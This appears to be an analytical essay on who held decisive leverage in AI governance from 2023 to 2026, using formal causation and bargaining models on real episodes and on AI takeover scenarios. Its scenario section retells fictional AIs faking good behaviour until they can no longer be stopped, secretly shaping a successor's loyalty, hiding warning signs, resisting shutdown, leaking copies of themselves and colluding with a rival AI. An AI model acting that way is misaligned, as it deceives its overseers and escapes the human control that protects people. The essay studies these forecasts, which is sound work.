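# Who held decisive leverage in AI governance episodes, 2023 to 2026

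## What decisive leverage means and how to test for it

AI governance is the set of decisions that companies, governments and courts make about who may build, sell and use advanced AI systems, and on what terms. These decisions multiplied after OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some lasted, while others were undone within days. For each one, we can ask who could have changed the outcome. In stories about AI escaping human control, the head of one AI company and the US president usually make the crucial choices. We can use the years since 2023 to check whether so few people really hold power over AI.

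| Date | Decision | Who formally took it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to December 2025 | The US tightens, then partly loosens, its licensing of AI chip exports to China | US Department of Commerce |
| 30 October 2023 | An executive order sets reporting duties for developers of the largest AI models | President Joe Biden |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI fires its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI's board of directors |
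| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI | European Parliament and Council (the member governments) |
| 29 September 2024 | California rejects SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for large AI models | Governor Gavin Newsom |
| 20 January 2025 | A new president rescinds the 2023 executive order | President Donald Trump |
| July and August 2025 | AI companies sign or refuse the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | Each company for itself |
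| October 2025 | China widens its export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need | China's Ministry of Commerce |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon designates the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk | US Department of Defense |
| May and June 2026 | Federal decisions on AI policy | The US president |

The right-hand column records formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, which does not always determine the outcome. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman, but he got his job back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) dates his return to 22 November 2023, five days after the firing.

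### Leverage, influence and luck

An actor (a person, company or government) has decisive leverage over an outcome if it could have changed that outcome by acting differently while the others acted as they did. It need not have used that leverage or wanted to. For example, a governor who signed a bill he could have blocked had decisive leverage over it.

Influence is broader than decisive leverage. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. A company that persuades legislators to narrow one definition in a law has influenced the law. If the law would have passed anyway, the company had no decisive leverage over its passage, though it may have had decisive leverage over the definition.

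How much a group lobbies is a poor guide to either. Dür points out that groups sometimes lobby to recruit members or keep existing ones happy, whatever the effect on policy. They may also lobby very little because officials have already given them what they want. His example is the EU's farm policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform.

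Getting the outcome you wanted also does not show that you caused it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. Suppose a chipmaker's favourite export rule had a 70 per cent chance of adoption without its lobbying and a 75 per cent chance with it. The chipmaker would probably get the rule and its lobbyists would probably take the credit, although their work raised the chance of adoption by only five percentage points.

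Lukes and Haglund object to this distinction. They criticize Keith Dowding, who extended Barry's idea and argued that owners of capital are "systematically lucky", meaning that governments protect business interests without business having to ask. Lukes and Haglund answer that businesses constrain politicians just by carrying on business, since jobs and investment affect elections, and that chance is a bad explanation when outcomes match a group's interests year after year. This is a fair point, so the definition of leverage must count moving a factory or cancelling a data centre as "acting differently", as well as hiring lobbyists. A company that never contacted an official may have had leverage because the official worried about what it would do. But someone still has to show that the official would have decided otherwise without that worry, and a match between the company's interests and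 the outcome is not enough to show this.

### The counterfactual test

The test for decisive leverage is whether the outcome would have changed if one actor had done something else it could have done, while the others acted as they did.

The test should hold fixed the other actors' aims and ways of responding, but let their actions change. Suppose a company's employees threaten to quit and its directors give way. If the test froze the directors' actions, no threat could ever count as leverage, because threats work by changing what other people do. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, uses a model of causation that avoids this problem. The model consists of variables and equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. To ask a counterfactual question, one sets a single variable by hand and leaves all the other equations alone. In the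 employees' case, one sets whether they threaten to quit, and the directors' actions follow from their unchanged aims and ways of responding.

The outcome also needs a precise description. Whether Europe would pass an AI law and whether that law would cover general-purpose models are separate questions, and different people may have had decisive leverage over each. Dür notes that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse, so the description has to include the terms of a decision as well as whether one was made.

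Decisive leverage is easiest to identify in small votes. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from defence work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. If either Katsas or Rao had voted the other way, Anthropic would have won the case, so each had decisive leverage over the ruling. More than one person can have decisive leverage over the same outcome, because one person's having it does not reduce another's.

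### When several causes would each have sufficed

The simple test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. Chockler and Halpern imagine an election in which Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Mr B would still have won if any one voter had switched, so the test wrongly implies that none of the eleven caused his victory, even though they were the only people who voted.

Their remedy is to ask how much else would have to change before a given voter mattered. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the actor pivotal, meaning that the outcome now turns on what that actor does. The actor's degree of responsibility is then

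1/(k + 1)

and an actor that was no cause of the outcome gets 0. In the 11 to 0 election, five other voters must switch sides before the sixth can matter. That brings the count to 6 to 5, and one more switch hands victory to Mr G. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Had Mr B won by 6 to 5 in the first place, k would have been 0 and each of his voters would have had degree 1. In an election won by 1,001 votes to 0, each voter has degree 1/501.

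An actor has decisive leverage when k is 0. The fractions measure how far an actor was from having it. They are not shares of a total, so they don't have to add up to one (eleven voters at 1/6 each add up to nearly two). *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

The degree of responsibility still misses some differences in leverage. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the same candidate. If the first voter could split his votes 500 to 500, the single vote would decide the election. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concedes that the second voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the same as if he controlled hundreds of votes. The measure also counts changes regardless of how likely they were, so five wavering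 legislators count as five changes and one immovable president counts as one.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes and which cases it allows, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, each child has degree 1/2. If we add variables for whose rock hit, Billy's degree drops to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1. Suzy's falls back to 1/2 if we rule out the case in which Billy throws and misses, because his aim is perfect. Anyone who claims that a backup cause stood ready in a political episode, such as a second investor or a second veto, should therefore show that it would really have operated.

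All of this concerns what happened, but people making decisions during a crisis often do not know whether they are pivotal. For them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the actor thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. In an example with ten marksmen firing at a prisoner, exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but if each thinks he is equally likely to hold it, each has degree of blame 1/10. A forecaster who asks who will control a future decision is in much the same position as the marksmen.

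### Outside options and the split of a bargain

Many of the episodes were negotiations, with no vote to count. In those cases, the alternative action worth testing is usually refusal. The effect of refusing depends on the parties' outside options, meaning what each would get if it walked away from the bargain.

The standard prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set it out, the two sides settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. Let N be the surplus, the amount by which the value of agreement exceeds the two outside options added together. If one side gains x, the other gains N − x, and the product x(N − x) is largest when x is half of N. So, where the parties can divide the value freely,

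a side's payoff = its outside option + ½ × (total value of agreement − both outside options)

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house as an example. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 of value. If the talks collapse because the housing market has picked up, Aruna will make £3,000 by selling to somebody else and Mohan will gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. That leaves a surplus of £10,000. If the two are equally patient and equally averse to risk, they split it evenly and the price is £58,000, which gives Aruna a gain of £8,000 and Mohan £12,000. If Aruna's fallback were £8,000 instead of £3,000, the surplus would shrink to £5,000 and the price would rise to £60,500, an increase of half the improvement in her fallback.

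However, the formula overstates the power of threats to walk out. In Muthoo's example, the market ends the talks and forces both sides onto their fallbacks. Suppose instead that Aruna can choose whether to take another buyer's offer, and that without it she and Mohan would have settled on £60,000. An offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, because Mohan knows she would rather take his £60,000, but an offer of £65,000 forces him to match it. Binmore and colleagues also find that the option to leave has no effect unless it beats the deal the two sides would otherwise reach. So a middling alternative supplier may give a government no extra bargaining power, whereas one nearly as good as the incumbent may give it a great deal.

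Nobody can value a government's access to an AI model in pounds, so the formula is useful here mainly for showing which side should get the better terms, namely the one that would lose less from a breakdown. However, Muthoo notes that negotiators strengthen their position if they have made it harder for themselves to back down, for instance by stirring up the public beforehand. If both sides do this with incompatible demands, they may get no deal.

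### What evidence can settle the matter

We can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise, so a test for decisive leverage has to rely on evidence about the surrounding facts. Vote counts and dated official texts are the most reliable evidence, because anyone can check them and a count often gives k directly. But they don't show why people voted as they did. A lopsided final vote may also follow a fight that was settled earlier, and Dür warns that researchers who look only at the last stage of lawmaking will miss whoever shaped the first draft.

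Court records come next. A ruling fixes the legal position and gives public reasons for it, but a court decides only the question before it. In May 2026 a jury rejected a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, against Altman and the company. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, former colleagues testified that Altman was a liar, but the jury rejected the suit because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether their testimony was true.

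Sworn testimony is good evidence of what a witness did, especially where a document backs it up. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, the OpenAI co-founder confirms sending a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors rather than to the whole board, and the memo was an exhibit. But witnesses have interests. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Witnesses also misremember, for example by reading later knowledge back into earlier events, one of the common errors Dür lists. The counterfactual test depends on what somebody else would have done, and a witness's guess about that is no more reliable for being made under oath.

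Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. A letter sent on Tuesday did not cause an irrevocable decision that officials made on Monday, unless they expected the letter. It could have caused a decision made on Wednesday, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

Anonymous press accounts rank below even participants' on-record claims as evidence. They are often the only source on a private meeting, and some are accurate, but a reader can't tell what the source stood to gain, and two newspapers may be quoting the same person. On the record, lobbyists tend to advertise their impact and officials tend to deny it. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has all the influence. He recommends combining methods. Tracing a decision step by step tends to miss influence that left no trail,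 while comparing outcomes with what each group wanted tends to overstate it. A verdict is reasonably safe when the two methods agree.

### One decision or a lasting one

Real authority is the ability to make a decision and have it last. OpenAI's directors passed the counterfactual test on a Friday, but their decision had been reversed by the following Wednesday. The test therefore has to cover what happens after the losers have had time to appeal, resign, sue or take their business elsewhere. Barry's account of power helps here because it ties power to the amount of opposition an actor can overcome. A director whose vote decides a matter only while investors and staff stay quiet has less power than one whose vote would decide it even if they resisted.

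The result of the test can therefore depend on when one applies it. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Press Rundown explains that the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations and that the judge had ruled on only one of them. Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Anyone who applied the test in the week of the first ruling would have concluded that one judge had undone the decision.

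## Who makes the decisions in AI takeover scenarios

A takeover scenario is a dated or staged story of how AI systems could overpower their human overseers. The author has to explain who was in charge of the AI that got out of hand, what they knew, and why nobody stopped them. These details amount to claims about who holds decisive leverage. Some authors make these claims explicit by including a branch point, where one decision determines how the story ends.

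### Stories from before 2023

Many later writers use a plot from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down, and turns on them once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his account, the AI makes the decisions that count during the takeover itself. Before that, the humans who matter are those running the leading project, who let the AI out of its test environment after a long run of good results. Bostrom also discusses whether that project would belong to a company, a state or a group of states, and whether a government would notice it in time to take control of it.

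The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people keep control of the AI and use it to take over the world. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds a system called Prometheus. The team uses it to earn money from paid online tasks, then moves on to films, news media and politics until the team effectively runs the planet. The company's chief executive had dreamed of building such a machine. No government learns enough about it to interfere.

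*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe in which nobody makes a fatal choice, and the outcome would be much the same even if every executive were replaced. In the first half, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. In the second half, AI systems that have learned to seek influence spread through the economy and then fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

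Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, made that point his thesis in *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management because those that do outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to live. A chief executive who refuses to automate loses business to companies that do, so a great many would have to refuse together before any one refusal mattered. This makes k very large in Chockler and Halpern's measure.

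Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes the coming years one at a time. Companies build larger models, and governments and political movements use them for propaganda and censorship, but hardly any event depends on one official's decision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge.) The post ends before any takeover. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and the sequel he had promised had to wait until he left.

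In 2022 Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about a fictional AI company called Magma. Cotra's Magma races competitors to train a powerful model on human feedback, takes only the obvious safety precautions, and probably loses control of the model as a result. Karnofsky gave Magma a modest lead and asked what it should do with it, alongside a fictional agency that monitors AI projects. Both put the company at the centre, partly because they wanted to work out what such a company should do, which required a company that was able to act.

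The same caution applies to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies and choose policies and research priorities. A game has to give every player something to decide, so the choice of roles isn't evidence that such leaders would hold real power. The games may still show how leaders would behave if they had it.

### From a national project to an oversight committee

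Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take control of the most advanced AI work from company heads around 2027 or 2028. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares this effort to the Manhattan Project. In his scenario, the leading companies join more or less voluntarily, and Congress provides the money. China mainly steals secrets, although Aschenbrenner recommends offering it a deal once the US has a secure lead.

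*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an outside evaluation, rated three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for who decides because a government can't easily gather AI development into one guarded project while anybody can download a capable model.

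*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of who decides. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 secretly works to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

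In the scenario "AI 2027", only 200people at OpenBrain, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what is going on in January 2027. In February the company shows its latest model to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A note explains that Congress and the courts can't do so because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. The president receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalisation. He defers to his advisers from the technology industry and does little more than add security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

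In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Amid the public outcry, the White House expands the Pentagon contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but back off after intense employee protests. Worried researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

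The scenario branches at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's safety fixes only make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 for advice. Agent-5 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

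In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting each other and shuts Agent-4 down. To protect the American lead, the president then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He closes the most advanced projects of five trailing US companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It ends up controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

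The counterfactual test gives different results for the two endings if we assume that a tied vote would leave Agent-4 running, since it is already in use. In the slowdown ending, any one of the six who voted to slow down could have kept Agent-4 running by switching sides, so each had decisive leverage. In the race ending, one switch would only have produced a tie, and stopping Agent-4 would have taken two. Each of the six in that majority therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Human survival depends on the votes of one or two committee members, whom the scenario does not identify.

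The vote is not a firm forecast, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4 scheming, in which case the committee would have no evidence to vote on.

### Scenarios that change the cast

Early in 2026, a follow-up written with the AI Futures Project's team changed two features of the story. OpenBrain now has two American competitors a month behind, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The president orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4 and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It later leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and over a dozen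 start using it. The crisis ends in December 2027 with a treaty between the US, China and others, on terms that three AI systems have worked out among themselves.

In the group's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), the US and Chinese governments make the main decision, agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The writers present this as a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its incentives. The exercise therefore assumes a wise US president who proposes the agreement, but the writers had to make China's acceptance believable. They argue that China would also worry about losing control and, because it is behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

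Not all scenario writers think that power will be concentrated. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts five scenarios, each with two endings, by whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It leaves open how many people are in control, whereas *AI 2027* settles this by giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

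### Six assumptions about who matters

The scenarios in which a few people decide everything, above all *AI 2027*, rest on six assumptions that real events can test.

| Assumption | Episodes that test it |
|---|---|
| The decisions of company heads stand | OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman |
| The US executive branch acts as one body | Biden's 2023 order and its rescission; the federal decisions of May and June 2026 |
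| China is a rival or a thief, and doesn't bargain over US policy | US chip export controls; China's rare-earth controls |
| Investors, suppliers and customers change little | The roles of Microsoft, Amazon and Google; the Pentagon as a buyer |
| Legislatures, US states and Europe change little | SB 1047; the EU AI Act; the EU code of practice |
| The turning points are deliberate choices | All of the episodes |

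None of the six holds in every scenario, and *AI 2027* itself departs from several of them.

Tegmark's Omega Team fits the assumption about company heads best. In *AI 2027*, the chief executive survives an attempt to remove him and steers the committee with his compromise plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention OpenBrain's board of directors in passing, when they compare the staff's weak grasp of what the AIs are doing to the board's grasp of the company. Aschenbrenner contradicts the assumption, and so does the 2026 follow-up, in which OpenBrain's head loses most of the company's computing power. The heads of the trailing companies in *AI 2027* give up their projects in return for places in the merged one. According to one note, the president's order works politically and legally because they cooperate and don't sue. According to another, taking their data centres would be a huge political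 and legal nightmare if they resisted. So they could have blocked the plan by refusing to cooperate.

By 2026 the AI Futures Project seems to have lowered its estimate of how much any one company head could do. Its *AI 2040* guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. *AI 2040* also doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. If that is right, a competitor would soon overtake a company whose chief executive stopped, so he could change his own company's conduct but probably not the outcome of the race.

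The assumption that the executive branch is united has the fewest counterexamples. Officials in *AI 2027* argue about nationalisation and the risk of rogue AI, but the president decides and the departments comply. In the follow-up, the Department of Energy runs the tests on Agent-4 and federal leaders disagree over the results, but the White House still settles the matter. The 6–4 vote may be the main exception, since the government's members could have voted on opposite sides, but the story doesn't include their individual votes. In these texts, disagreement within the government ends once a decision is made, and nobody who loses the argument in one office goes on to win it in another.

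In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model, but also tries to negotiate with the US. Its approaches to American diplomats in August 2027 lead nowhere. In the race ending, its leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. In the slowdown ending, the two governments discuss several kinds of agreement in December 2027 and settle on none. They reach a deal only later, on terms that favour the US, which by then has more capable AI and more computing power. China therefore has nothing to offer or threaten, short of war over Taiwan, that would make the US give up its lead. Taiwan's factories make more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. In the later scenarios, however, the US agrees to hold back its own AI development.

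Kokotajlo has since given some of the initiative back to the US government. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), recorded that July, he said the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and slowing the US would slow China too. His team gave the plan in *AI 2040*, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

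Business partners mostly have minor roles. In *AI 2027*, investors put large sums into AI start-ups, and the unnamed cloud company that supplies OpenBrain with computing power appears only in a note. Astral Codex Ten, describing *AI 2040*, writes that the two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. The Pentagon is an exception among customers, because the government uses its contract with OpenBrain to impose security clearances and, later, the Oversight Committee. Commercial pressure causes harm in the follow-up. Companies release their models early because they need revenue and investment to build more data centres, and one model's faulty software update kills four hospital patients. Competition for business drives the whole plot of Critch's story.

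Congress has little influence in *AI 2027*. It issues subpoenas, many of its members say that stopping AI is their top priority, and in the slowdown ending it passes some payments for displaced workers. US states appear in a note on how the White House could help OpenBrain by overriding their laws. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain doesn't count internal use as deployment, so it shows the institute nothing. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, to no effect. In *AI 2040*, according to Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the US and China join the regime as observers with not quite a vote, since none of them could do much with AI anyway.

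Some scenarios do give legislatures and US allies a role. Aschenbrenner's depends on Congress for funding. In the follow-up, Congress makes companies hand over their models for national security tests and sets aside $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. Close US allies also get limited votes on the oversight committee. Europe takes an active part in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, in which AI progress levels off. Even in *AI 2027*, the committee gives both main parties equal access to its AI before the 2028 election, partly because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly to anything else. They influence the committee without having to act, as Dür's farm lobbies did.

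The last assumption, that turning points are deliberate choices, does not hold in Christiano's and Critch's scenarios. It holds only partly in *AI 2027*, where the committee's vote is deliberate but the committee exists largely because of a leak that nobody in charge wanted. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues name December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. Officials make no major decision that month, but keep giving Agent-5 more work because it does the work well.

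### The defence that the stories describe a later stage

Events from 2023 to 2026 may be a poor test of these assumptions. The crucial scenes in the scenarios involve AI systems much more capable than those in the early episodes, and that difference could change who has leverage. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that it steamrolls everything else, and the history of the world becomes the history of AI.

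The argument is stronger when divided into four parts: speed, secrecy, automation and rising stakes. In AI 2027, Agent-4's copies make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week by September 2027, so a parliament that takes two years to pass a law can't keep up. A legislature also can't regulate a model it has never heard of, and only about 250 people know what OpenBrain's best system can do. Automation means that a walkout does less harm, because the company needs fewer people. When the Pentagon's security rules force some of OpenBrain's employees out in May 2027, the loss is "only somewhat costly", and by June most of the remaining staff can't usefully contribute. As the stakes rise, a president who believes that a two-month lead decides the future may override objections that would have stopped him in 2024.

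These points are reasonable, but they don't support all six assumptions equally. Speed weakens courts and parliaments most. It weakens investors and employees much less, because they can act within days, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. Automation weakens employees in particular, but *AI 2027* is inconsistent about this. In the scenario, employee protests save the chief executive in October 2027, four months after most of the staff have stopped being useful. Perhaps the White House feared the publicity more than the loss of labour. If so, staff could keep some leverage for longer than the automation argument implies. Suppliers might gain leverage, since a lack of computing power limits OpenBrain's research by then, and whoever can withhold chips or electricity can slow it down.

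Estimates of how far away that later stage is depend on the scenario's forecasts, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have started to grade their own. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first year with what happened. In February it found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 per cent. Some forecasts were too high. The best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

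In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later, so the slower pace does not quite mean the forecast failed. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A month later Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved slightly earlier.

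The grades measure how fast the technology and the industry have moved, and have almost no bearing on who holds power. The 2025 chapters of *AI 2027* are about products, data centres and training methods. The scenario's first important government decision comes in mid-2026, when China's leader starts to nationalise AI research. The Pentagon quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain late that year. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still misjudge whether a president can give an AI company orders.

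### What early episodes can still test

An early episode can shift the burden of proof for a claim about 2028, though it can't refute the claim on its own. If investors overruled a board in 2023, a writer who has investors do nothing in 2027 should explain what changed. Faster AI research might explain why a court no longer matters, but not why a cloud company that has a contract and can turn off the power no longer does.

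The crisis in *AI 2027* takes less than three months, from the leak in October to the last chance of control in December. In the real dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, and the rulings described earlier came in late August and September. This delay supports the writers' low opinion of courts, since a court working at that pace would have ruled after the crisis was over unless a judge issued an emergency order in the meantime.

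The early period also matters within the story. The White House creates the Oversight Committee by amending a contract that the Pentagon and OpenBrain signed in 2026, before Agent-4 existed, rather than by passing a law or seizing the company. Had OpenBrain refused that contract or negotiated different terms, the government would have needed another way into the company in October 2027, with a two-month lead at risk. Real companies and the real Pentagon were settling terms of this kind in 2026, so who could walk away from those negotiations also matters for the scenario's later stages.

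## Formal authority: the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still had full legal power over the organisation. The commercial work took place in a subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 to raise money and that capped investors' returns. Microsoft had invested $13 billion (Piedmont Exedra, 2026), and other investors and employees also held stakes. None of them could vote on who ran OpenAI. Microsoft's contracts gave it a say in certain major decisions, but it had no board seat and no formal part in choosing the chief executive.

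The directors had some reason to think this arrangement would hold. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she saw its structure as a defence against pressure from investors. Piedmont Exedra also reported the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, which may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Nonprofits have no owners, so no shareholders could vote OpenAI's directors out.

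In November 2023 the board had six directors: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became true only after several directors left. If a dismissal required a majority of all six, Sutskever and all three outsiders had to support it, so each of them had decisive leverage.

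### Knowing more and being able to leave

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. One of its examples is a board and its managers. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The superior can always overrule him, but she does so only if she knows enough to choose better. Otherwise she approves his proposal because she might pick something worse.

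Suppose the superior learns what she needs to know with probability E and the subordinate does so with probability e. He gets his way when he is informed and she is not, so

probability that the subordinate decides = (1 − E) × e

If a board understands one decision in five and its executives understand nine in ten, the executives decide when only they understand the decision, which is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the time. The board's legal powers are the same whoever decides.

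This describes OpenAI before the firing quite well. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives another example: Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could hardly overrule decisions they had not heard about. In 2023 they began to hear more. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo, and the board used its formal authority soon after reading it. (Sutskever later conceded that he had checked little of what Murati told him, so the directors may have been less well informed than they believed.)

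In the basic model, the superior is now informed, she overrules the subordinate, and the game ends. Aghion and Tirole don't let the subordinate quit, because in their model the superior's decisions never leave him worse off on average than if nothing had happened. They add that quitting would be a natural addition if her preferred choice could hurt him badly. The version with quitting fits the days after the firing. Altman's side no longer needed to know more than the board, because the people on it could leave and the board couldn't run OpenAI without them.

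### From the vote to the settlement

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night and kept the decision from almost everyone else. Sutskever testified that he had kept his memo from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". The board told Altman at noon on Friday, California time. Murati had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

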